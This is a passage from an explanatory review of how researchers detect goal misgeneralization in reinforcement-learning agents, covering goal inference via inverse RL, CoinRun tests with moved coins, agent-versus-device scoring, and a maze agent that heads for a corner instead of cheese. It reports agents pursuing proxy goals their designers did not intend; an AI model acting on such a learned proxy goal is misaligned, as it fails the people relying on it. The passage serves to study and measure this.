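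Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policies are best in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A reward that is the same everywhere also can't be ruled out, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes could behave in any way. Amin and Singh call these cases representational unidentifiability.

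Experimental unidentifiability arises when two different rewards explain what the agent did in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behavior in some other environment. In one example, which is effectively a detour test, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. A second arrangement of walls reveals that y is rewarding. A third shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which relates the size of one reward to the other.

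Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralization to the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. The training reward may not determine which goal an agent learns, and the agent's behavior in a test may still be consistent with several goals. A new environment can distinguish between those goals if they call for different behavior there.

Amin and Singh put this mathematically. If an agent is acting optimally, its chosen action in each state must lead to at least as much expected return as any other action. Each such comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities from one environment form a set K, and observing the agent in more environments leaves only the rewards that belong to every set:

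K(E₁, …, Eₙ) = K(E₁) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ)

How quickly the set of candidate goals shrinks depends on which environments the experimenter can create. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or switch to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state, and the same procedure finds the least rewarding one. The agent then chooses between staying in a middling state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds reveals how good the middling state is. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε).

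Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested a case where the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. At each step, their greedy method chooses the maze that would shrink the set of possible rewards the most in the worst case. They prove that this method needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to guarantee nearly the same reduction.

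The best result from a single maze had an error above 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had reduced the largest error to about 0.27, while the better of two methods that picked mazes at random had left it at 0.97. The gap matters because missing one of the smaller rewards completely produces an error of 1. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because the mazes they typically picked provided no new information. In these simulations, the experimenter could see what the agent would do from every square, which takes far more observation than watching single episodes.

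### Choosing the most informative environment

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the same choice when observations are hard to obtain. They call the observed agent the expert and assume it follows the best policy for its reward, with a known amount of randomness. The learner has a fixed set of environments that share the reward but differ in their dynamics (the starting state and where each action leads). In each round, the learner picks an environment, observes the expert there and updates its estimate of the reward.

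Their criterion for choosing an environment P after k rounds is its information gain:

gain(P) = largest eigenvalue of H_k^(−1/2) × H_P × H_k^(−1/2)

H_P is a matrix that describes how strongly the expert's best policy in P responds to small changes in each part of the reward, and H_k is the sum of these matrices over the environments used so far. The gain is large when an environment gives information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Suppose the reward has two parts, and the observations so far give 100 units of information about the first and 1 unit about the second. An environment that gives 10 more units about the first has a gain of 10/100, or 0.1. One that gives half a unit about the second has a gain of 0.5/1, or 0.5, so the method picks it even though it gives less information in total.

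The calculation requires a reasonable estimate of the reward, so the method first takes the environments in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the expected shortfall in the worst environment of the set falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. Their guarantee for taking environments in turn throughout weakens as the set grows, because that approach keeps returning to environments where more demonstrations add little information.

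In the main test, an expert navigated 100 random mazes with three goal squares of different value. The test used a closely related version of the criterion, based on a determinant. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations, so the warm-up, which the proof requires, slowed the method in practice.

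The advantage depends on how the available environments differ. In smaller tests with ten environments per set, choosing carefully made no difference when all ten revealed the same information. When they were all about equally different from one another, the method chose them almost equally often. It helped most when some were near-duplicates and others were unusual. After 100 demonstrations from sets of this kind, the learned reward's worst-case shortfall across 1,000 new environments was 0.126, compared with 0.196 for using the environments in turn. The shortfall was 0.165 for an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which selects environments where the current estimate is likely to perform worst.

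The method often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert moved at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. Like the maze with the cheese behind unbroken walls, such a maze has no value for training against a proxy goal, but someone watching the agent can still learn from it. They might learn less from watching a trained network, which has no particular reason to move at random when its goal is out of reach.

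*CRED* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning what people want. People compare pairs of trajectories, and the method searches for environment parameters that should make their answers most informative about the reward they have in mind.

None of these experiments tested a network for a suspected proxy goal. Using the methods for that task raises a problem, because inverse reinforcement learning treats every action as a sensible step toward something. If a network gets stuck or moves erratically in an unfamiliar level, the method would attribute a strange reward to it instead of recognizing a capability failure. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold with an imperfect expert, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short. The settings that best separate the goals in theory may also be the least like training, so a tester may have to accept a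 less informative level that the agent can still navigate.

The theory also assumes that someone has already described what the reward could depend on. Amin and Singh assign a reward to each square of a grid, and Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method can't find a feature that is missing from the description, whichever environments are chosen. Even for features that are included, Villin and colleagues prove that some error can remain in new environments if no available environment reveals the relevant part of the reward. Reducing this error requires adding a different kind of environment, because more demonstrations from the same set don't help.

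## Scoring the runs: moving the coin in CoinRun

After finding a setting that separates the candidate goals, a tester still has to judge from the runs which goal the agent is pursuing. At least three groups have tested agents on CoinRun levels with the coin moved, and their results show that simply counting the coins collected can mislead in several ways.

### Three outcomes but only two scores

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the early version of the CoinRun paper, counted two kinds of failure. In one, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In the other, it misses the coin and makes its way to the end. Together with success, this gives three outcomes:

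| Outcome | Reward | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the coin | 10 | It sought the coin, or ran into it by accident |
| The agent reaches the end without the coin | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |
| The agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either | 0 | Capability failure |

Reward can't distinguish the last two, because only the coin gives reward under the rules that Cobbe and colleagues set. If an agent averages 4 points out of 10, it took the coin in 40% of the levels. The other 60% could be all deaths, all skillful runs to the far end, or any mixture. DeepMind's page of randomly selected recordings, *coinrun videos*, describes skillful runs in which the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end of the level, and earns nothing before time runs out.

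The tester therefore has to log the agent's position as well as its reward, and the order of events, because reaching the right-hand wall doesn't end the episode. An agent may run to the wall and then turn back for the coin, like the mouse that visits the corner before it fetches the cheese. Recording that run only as "coin taken" would hide the detour to the wall.

Runs in which the agent gets stuck are harder to classify. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a level with monsters near the coin. An agent with ordinary training stayed on the left and never approached them, while an agent that had learned to seek the coin jumped straight to it. The ordinary agent's run counts as a capability failure because it made no progress. But the monsters were a serious obstacle only for an agent heading for the far end, so its goal probably contributed to the failure.

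*Goal Misgeneralization* deals with such cases in its definition, which requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Provisionally, this means that a little more training would be enough for the agent to achieve it. Another check is to also score the same runs by the proxy goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do for their maze agents. An agent with a low return on the intended goal and a high return on the proxy has clearly kept its skills.

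The test levels that Koch and colleagues used had new layouts as well as a randomly placed coin, so a tester also needs a control. Running the agent on new layouts with the coin still at the end shows how much of any drop in performance comes from the layouts alone. Test and training levels can also differ in unplanned ways. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, Jacob Hilton pointed out that part of their analysis used a network trained on the original CoinRun but tested it on a modified version of the slightly different Procgen game.

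### Coins hit by accident

An agent that runs right will touch some coins because they lie in its path. Before treating a collected coin as a sign of the intended goal, the tester has to know the accidental-hit baseline, the rate at which an agent that ignores the coin would reach it anyway.

One way to measure how often the agent gets the coin by accident is to make the coin invisible while still counting contact with it, as Shah and colleagues did when they replicated the CoinRun experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent can't seek an invisible coin, so any contact with it is accidental. An agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so whatever reward it got on the modified levels came from accidental contact.

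Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a program that chooses at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It took the coin in 55.50% of levels with randomly placed coins. Their standard agent, which they trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end, took it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That is only 3.63 percentage points more than a program that ignores the coin, so the agent's score alone doesn't show that it usually pursued the coin.

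Even that small lead needn't mean the agent is pursuing coins. Chance is unlikely to explain it. If the program also ran on 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the lead. Skill is a better explanation. The program jumps at random, so it presumably dies early more often, in lava or by running into monsters, and therefore passes fewer coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this plausible, and they looked at the agent's behavior to check. In one level it went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

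The invisible coin is the better baseline in this respect because it compares the agent with itself, which holds skill constant. The tester can also run every level twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, and look only at the levels where the outcome changes. But the agent always had a visible coin at the end of its training levels, so removing the coin from the image might disturb its behavior in some other way.

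A baseline also depends on where the coins are. In the replication, Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. An agent running along the ground is likely to touch more of these coins than coins on high ledges. This is one reason to measure the baseline in the same levels as the test and to compare figures between papers carefully. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues reported, and that a member of the earlier team confirmed that the two papers used different baselines.

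A tester also needs to know how well an agent that does seek the coin would score. Armstrong and colleagues built one with ACE, a proprietary algorithm that keeps learning in the test levels without receiving any reward there. After exploring 50 of these levels, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them using example images, and the agent trained on the chosen one. The agent then took the coin in 71.70% of levels. A second version pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, and took the coin in 65.42% of levels.

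Raw percentages understate these differences, because the simple program already gets more than half of the coins. The gain can instead be expressed as a share of the coins that the program missed:

corrected score = (agent's rate − baseline rate) / (1 − baseline rate)

This gives about 8% for the standard agent and 36% for the ACE agent with the human choice. The 8% is best read as an upper limit on coin-seeking, since skill may account for all of it. The 36% reflects a real change in behavior. In the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", seems to overstate the result.

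### A few misplaced coins in training

The same three outcomes can show how firmly an agent has learned the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, then tested them on levels where the coin's position was always random. The more often an agent had trained with a randomly placed coin, the less often it ran past the coin to the end.

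Another commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, observed that when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of training episodes, goal failures were about a third as frequent as with no random placement. The share needed to change most of the behavior will differ between environments and training methods.

The commenter also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as goal failures declined. He guessed that these agents had learned that the task involved more than going right, but weren't yet skilled enough to do it. This seems reasonable, since fetching a coin from a ledge takes moves that an agent rarely needs when it only runs right. When capability failures rise, a fall in goal failures can overstate the improvement. As an invented example, suppose goal failures fell from 30% of runs to 10%, while capability failures rose from 10% to 18%. The agent would then take the coin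 in 72% of runs instead of 60%, a gain of 12 percentage points, although goal failures fell by 20. A tester should therefore report all three outcomes.

In their replication, Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They trained agents with the coin anywhere from a chosen point to the end, tested each agent on 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results over ten training seeds. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in it. They had never seen a coin near the start or in the middle, so they had learned more than the coin positions used in training.

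The 2% is the share of training levels with a misplaced coin in the first experiment, where the coin could be anywhere in the level. The 20% is the stretch at the end of the level where the second experiment placed coins. Misplaced coins were therefore never far from the end in the second experiment, but they were common. Shah and colleagues chose positions in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so a coin in the last 20% would have had three possible positions, only one of them at the very end, and roughly two-thirds of those training levels would have had the coin somewhere else. Both experiments show that placing some coins away from the end can teach an agent to pursue the coin, but neither establishes the smallest amount of variety needed.

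### Comparing an agent with a device

Sorting runs by outcome relies on a judgment that reaching the end of a level is competent behavior. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal criterion intended to replace that judgment with a calculation, which compares an agent explanation of a path with a device explanation. The criterion builds on a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

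Suppose both explanations are equally likely beforehand. After seeing a path, the tester can calculate

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In words, the probability that the system is an agent is the share of the total that the agent explanation contributes.

In the 20-by-20 grid world that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent term models an agent that usually takes the best step toward a goal square and otherwise moves at random. For each possible goal square, the calculation averages over every possible rate of random moves, and it then averages over all the goals. The device term models a device that responds only to its last direction of movement and the kind of square ahead in that direction, such as an empty square or a wall. A rule assigns an action to each combination, again with some random moves, and the calculation averages over all such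 rules.

The probabilities are tiny, so the results appear as negative logarithms. A lower number means the explanation fits better, and each drop of 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Type of path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
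| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Intended behavior with a moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing policy's path was about 8 million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, because the two scores, 14.1 and 30, differ by 15.9, and e^15.9 is about 8 million. The intended behavior gives much the same result, so the test doesn't detect a wrong goal by itself. It shows only that the system is pursuing some goal, and a low reward then shows that this goal isn't the intended one.

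The capability failure was much less clear. That policy moved at random for up to 50 steps unless it crossed a route it had memorized. Any given sequence of 50 random moves in four directions has a probability of (1/4)⁵⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3. The device explanation scored 69, hardly better than assuming every move was random. The policy was labeled "device" mainly because the agent explanation did slightly worse.

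These paths are also cleaner than those a trained network is likely to produce. The researchers generated them by rule, for example by taking the shortest path to the old goal, to imitate what their networks had done in larger mazes. The results show that the formula can separate ideal cases, but not how it would classify an agent that hesitates at every monster while heading for the end of a level.

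Applying the test to CoinRun would take far more computing time. In a grid with 400 squares, a computer can easily work out the best step toward every square from every other. In a game that the agent sees as pixels, each candidate goal might need its own trained policy, and a single CoinRun training run took Koch and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, 400 goals would take 12,000 hours, and someone would first have to find a way to choose them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems made up of several agents don't fit the two categories well.

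Later researchers have looked for versions that scale better. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses a different model of behavior and can work with goals whose parameters can be adjusted gradually, like a neural network's weights. The paper suggests that this might allow neural networks to represent the goals. For now, researchers score the coin experiments using counts and recordings.

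### How low is a low reward?

Goal misgeneralization requires the agent to earn a low reward in the new environment, but the definition has no baseline for "low". The obvious baseline is the best possible return, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues use in their theory. They count an agent as having failed if its average regret, or shortfall from that return, exceeds β × C in the new levels, where β is the share of those levels that are distinguishing and C is the loss that makes a level count as distinguishing. If 90% of the levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the agent fails if it loses more than 0.45 on average.

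Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that falling short of the best possible result is little evidence of harm, since an agent can do so and still be useful. They also reject the worst possible result as a comparison, because it represents an agent that deliberately works against its designers. The usual worry is an agent that pursues something else and causes harm as a side effect.

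They propose two other reference points. The first is the value of deploying no agent at all, which they call the baseline value. Anything below it is harmful, but a robot that breaks a vase is also below it, so they add a second point to measure the degree of harm. This is the orthogonal value, the expected value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what the designer wants. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

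V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × no-agent value

In their example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one desirable place and one to avoid. People have already moved the state toward the desirable place and will keep doing so if no agent arrives. The no-agent value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. No agent can score more than 10, because the reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that scores 8.5 is therefore imperfect but helpful, one that scores 7 is mildly harmful, and one that scores 3.9 has removed half the value people would have had without it.

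By this standard, the CoinRun agent does no harm. It earns 0 when it runs past the coin, and with no agent the character would stay where it is and also earn 0. The agent that followed a misleading partner around the colored spheres also pursued the wrong goal, but it did do harm. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, it accumulated negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

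Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including the designer's own preferences, so their definition applies more to a way of designing agents than to a single trained network. A tester can still test for harm by comparing the outcome with what would happen without the agent, as they do. To decide whether an agent learned to seek the coin, the tester would compare its score with the accidental-hit baseline and with a competent coin-seeker's score in the same levels.

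### Levels that no agent could solve

Moving objects at random can put the intended goal out of reach, as in the maze with the cheese walled off. An agent that runs to the end of a level with an unreachable coin has done nothing wrong. Koch and colleagues avoided this problem by placing coins only where the agent could reach them. Scoring by regret also solves it in principle, since regret is 0 when the best possible return is 0, but the tester then has to know the best possible return.

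*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that checks for this automatically. It first generates varied environments and tasks by dividing the range of each parameter into equal intervals and sampling from every interval. A planner, a search program independent of the agent, then looks for a sequence of actions that completes each task. The planner doesn't need to be given the rules, because it can try actions in the simulator and observe the results. When the agent fails a task, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner completed the task and to the environment if the planner found no solution.

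The check made a large difference in Lava, a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without stepping in lava. Of 10,000 generated setups, about 6,815 had no safe solution, and the standard agent made no errors in the remaining 3,185. A tester without a planner would have seen the agent fail about 68% of the time and might have retrained it when nothing was wrong with it. When the researchers gave the agent a faulty model, for instance one that left out the lava, it failed in about 2,138 of the solvable setups.

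The check depends on how well the planner works. In the game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on roughly 7,700 of the 10,000 setups, so their status is unknown. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, the same actions don't always produce the same result in the physics engine. AIProbe counted about 7,880 failures there but couldn't attribute them to the agent or the environment, because its planner relies on a predictable simulator.

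AIProbe also compares only whether the agent and the planner completed the task. A CoinRun agent that runs past a reachable coin and one that falls into lava would both count as agent errors, so the tester would still have to sort the failures by outcome. In CoinRun, the tester may be able to check many levels with less computation than a planner needs, by running an agent that trained with coins in varied positions. If that agent collects the coin, the level is solvable, but if it fails, the level could still be solvable.

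### How many runs are enough

The number of runs limits how small a difference a tester can detect. If Armstrong and colleagues had used 1,000 levels for each agent, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.2 percentage points, and a lead of 3.63 points could easily have been luck. With 50,000 levels, they could be confident the lead was real and then ask what caused it.

A result without exceptions needs the same care. The permeable-wall test, for example, produced no exceptions in 114 cases. If the true rate of exceptions is p, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

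p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 114 runs this is about 2.6%, so the agent might still stop at the wall or turn back as often as about once in 38 runs. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 runs without an exception, and 0.1% would take 2,995. These limits apply only to the network the researchers tested, in levels like theirs where it survived long enough to reach the wall.

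## Varying one setting by degrees: moving the cheese in mazes

The CoinRun tests mostly averaged an agent's results over every position where the coin might be. An agent that takes half of the coins wherever they are could get the same average as one that takes all the near coins and none of the far ones. A graded test can tell these agents apart because the tester changes one setting in small steps and records what the agent does at each step. The most detailed example comes from the maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese.

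### Widening the training region

Langosco and colleagues' first maze agent learned to go to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region at that corner, with sides of 1 to 16 squares, and tested them in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions did better in the test, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

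The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect proxy in training. With a 5×5 region, a mouse that walks to the corner square and stops will miss the cheese in most training levels, so training discourages that behavior. But training hardly discourages a compound goal, such as going to the top-right area and then taking any cheese nearby. An agent with that goal would do well in training and would also get the cheese in some test levels, when its route passed close enough.

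The size of the region is only a rough measure of how varied the training was, because the mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. A 5×5 region covers all of a small maze but only 4% of the largest. The agents had therefore trained with the cheese anywhere in small mazes, but what they learned evidently didn't carry over fully to large ones. How often the cheese leaves the corner probably matters too. In the 2025 remake by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, some training levels had the cheese in a region around the corner and the rest had it exactly in the corner. Standard training gave low returns in the test whatever the size of the region.

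### The choice at the decision square

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the 5×5 region. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At every step it receives an image of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode.

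When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes reached it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner. In a few mazes it went to neither place, and the team at first dismissed these as exceptions.

Many mazes can't be used to test whether the agent prefers the cheese or the corner, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. If the cheese isn't on the way to the corner, the paths to the two start out together and split at a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese inside the 5×5 training region, where it was probably only a few steps from the decision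 square. This left 5,239 runs.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, and its failures depended on where the cheese was. monte m, a member of the team, posted heatmaps of how often the agent reached cheese at different distances from the corner. It always succeeded within the training region, and its success rate fell as the cheese moved away, though not in a straight line. A single-switch test would have produced only the overall figure, which might suggest an agent that mostly learned the intended goal and otherwise fails at random.

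The heatmaps have two limitations. The block of squares with the fewest runs had only 35, so a rate of 50% there would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, so the heatmaps can't separate the effect of that distance from that of maze size or a longer walk.

To separate such effects, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an outcome from several measurements at once. Each measurement gets a coefficient, and a negative coefficient means that the outcome becomes less likely as the measurement grows. They fitted the model on 80% of the mazes, checked it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits. With three distances the model had the form

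P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

The table gives the meaning of each distance, along with the model's accuracy when the researchers left that distance out.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| a: from the cheese to the top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| b: from the decision square to the cheese, in steps walked | −0.577 | 81.9% |
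| c: from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. The model with all three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so it made over a third fewer errors. The researchers presumably measured each distance in standard deviations from its average, because the formula would give absurd results for distances in squares. If so, the agent has about a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in an average maze, and about a 49% chance if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner and nothing else changes. These figures only illustrate the formula. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs.

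All three signs are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grows. The first sign is probably negative because the cheese was always near the corner in training, and cheese near the corner looks more like the cheese that brought reward. We would expect the second sign from any agent that prefers shorter trips, but it could also arise because the agent picks its moves with some randomness, and a longer path gives it more chances to go wrong. For example, a hypothetical agent that makes the right move 99% of the time would complete a 10-step path without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a 40-step path only about 67% of the time.

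The third sign is the odd one because a mouse can't walk through walls, so its straight-line distance from the cheese doesn't affect how soon it gets there.

### Why straight lines tell against a simple goal

The simplest account of the agent's choices is that it puts one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, and discounts both by how long they take to reach. Suppose the cheese is worth v and lies b steps from the decision square, while the corner is worth w and lies k steps away. If the mouse has to choose between them, the cheese is the better choice when

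γ^b × v > γ^k × w, or b − k < ln(v/w) / ln(1/γ)

This formula depends only on step counts, so two mazes with the same step counts should lead to the same choice, whatever the shape of their paths. An effect of straight-line distance that remains after controlling for steps contradicts this account. A limited field of view can't explain the effect either, since the network sees the entire maze at every step. Mini and colleagues describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness to it.

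The discount rate used in training makes the simple account even less plausible. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a delay hardly reduces the value of a reward. If the mouse valued the cheese 5% more than the corner, it should choose the cheese even when it was 48 steps farther away. A trained network may not follow its training discount exactly, but if it did, a strong dependence on the number of steps would be surprising.

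The simple account also predicts that a longer walk to the corner should make the cheese more attractive. The evidence for this is mixed. Used alone, each of the distances from the decision square to the corner predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". But in an early regression with four measurements, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region had a positive coefficient. The researchers had expected a negative one and suspected an artifact. A commenter on their post thought the positive sign was natural, because a mouse should be less willing to go to a corner that is far away. The team's later analysis supported the artifact explanation, because the coefficient was negative when this distance was the only measurement in the model.

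The researchers suggested a more elaborate goal that might explain the two strongest effects. An agent might gain a little each turn from being near the top-right corner, gain a fixed amount from touching the cheese, discount the future, and not know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would lose more by pursuing cheese far from the corner. The researchers doubted that this goal would predict the agent's choices in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test. They preferred to describe the network as several competing influences whose strength depends on the situation, an idea they call shard theory. The regression is compatible with that description, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on a single goal.

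### Do the three distances hold up?

The main threat to the regression is that distances in a maze tend to rise and fall together. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese, in steps and in a straight line, had a correlation of 0.886. When two measurements are this similar, a regression can shift weight from one to the other almost arbitrarily, and even a coefficient's sign can mislead. Statisticians gauge the problem with the variance inflation factor:

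variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of a measurement's variation that the other measurements can predict. For these two distances, the variance inflation factor was about 4.65, above the researchers' warning threshold of 4. Each coefficient is therefore about twice as uncertain as it would be if the measurements were unrelated. For the distance from the cheese to the corner, the factor was 1.05.

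Mini and colleagues had started with 11 measurements. Six beat the 71.4% baseline when used alone, all with negative coefficients. The best, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, reached 77.5%. When the researchers put all six into one model, its accuracy rose to 84.1%, but some coefficients changed sign. For example, a longer walk from the cheese to the corner now seemed to make the agent more likely to fetch the cheese. The researchers took such a flip to mean that the coefficient couldn't be sensibly interpreted. They repeated the regression with 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the coefficients for the three distances in the table kept the same sign every time. (The paper prints one of the three as +0.523, evidently missing its minus sign.) In another 200 regressions on random subsets of the six measurements, the coefficients for the two distances from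 the decision square to the cheese never changed sign.

Stable signs are reassuring but don't prove that each distance has its own effect. Removing the steps to the cheese from the model lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. Removing the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers it by 0.7 points, or about seven of the roughly 1,050 mazes in each validation set. Removing both lowers it by 5.1 points, to 77.3%. Nearness to the cheese therefore clearly matters, but either measure can largely replace the other.

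Most of the earlier patterns reappeared in a second batch of 10,000 runs, but the researchers lost no accuracy at all when they dropped the third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. They couldn't explain this, and they suggested that measuring the agent's action probabilities near the decision square might give a clearer result than recording whether it got the cheese.

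The results were similar for agents trained with other regions. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-distance model to 13 agents, trained with regions from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps to the cheese and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The zeros occur because their regression penalizes large coefficients and sets a coefficient to exactly zero if it improves the fit too little.

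Correlations can't establish causes, so the researchers also edited mazes by hand. They redrew the walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese but left the decision square, the cheese and the corner in place, so both straight-line distances stayed the same. The agent was far less likely to head for the cheese when the path was longer. The researchers measured this by the probability of the first move toward the cheese, so mistakes accumulating over a longer path can't explain the result.

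This kind of edit provides the most convincing evidence in the study because it changes one distance and keeps the others fixed. Edits that changed the cheese's distance from the corner also had the expected effect. The straight-line distance to the cheese was harder to change on its own, and the few attempts gave mixed results that were hard to interpret.

The team ended up confident that the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner both influence the agent, but they had only weak evidence for the third distance. The neatest version of the argument against the simple discounted goal depends on that third distance, so the argument is less secure than it first appears. It can still rest on the cheese's distance from the corner, because a mouse that puts a fixed value on cheese should care how many steps away the cheese is but has no obvious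 reason to prefer cheese in one part of the maze.

### Evidence from inside the network

An agent could ignore distant cheese because it doesn't see the cheese or because it sees it and heads elsewhere. It isn't easy to tell which from behavior alone, so Mini and colleagues also examined the network. A layer about halfway through the network outputs 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They looked through these channels and found 11 in which high values followed the cheese as it moved.

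To test what these channels do, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the move. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry something else.

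The team also found that raising a single number in one channel often drew the mouse toward the matching spot in the maze. This worked less well for spots far from the path to the top-right corner, where real cheese is also less attractive. Raising a number in all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The team concluded that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found.

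### How near the cheese must be

A later study of the same network measured more directly how the cheese's influence changes with distance. The researchers removed all the walls and recorded which way the agent would move from every square, with and without cheese. Adding cheese changed the agent's preferred direction near the cheese but had little effect farther away. Without cheese, the agent clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near the edges or other corners. In the middle, its preferred directions looked arbitrary, so "go to the top-right corner" is also an incomplete description of the proxy goal.

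The researchers then put the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and at each step compared the network's internal values with and without the cheese. In the later layers, the difference was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and considerably smaller when the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

The researchers expected the later layers to contain no trace of the cheese when the mouse was far from it. To check, they trained simple classifiers to tell from the values in each layer whether the maze contained cheese. The classifiers were perfectly accurate in most layers and about 90% accurate at the final layer, which sets the action probabilities. This suggests that the agent doesn't overlook distant cheese, even though it barely affects the agent's moves. However, a classifier can pick up information that the network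 doesn't use.

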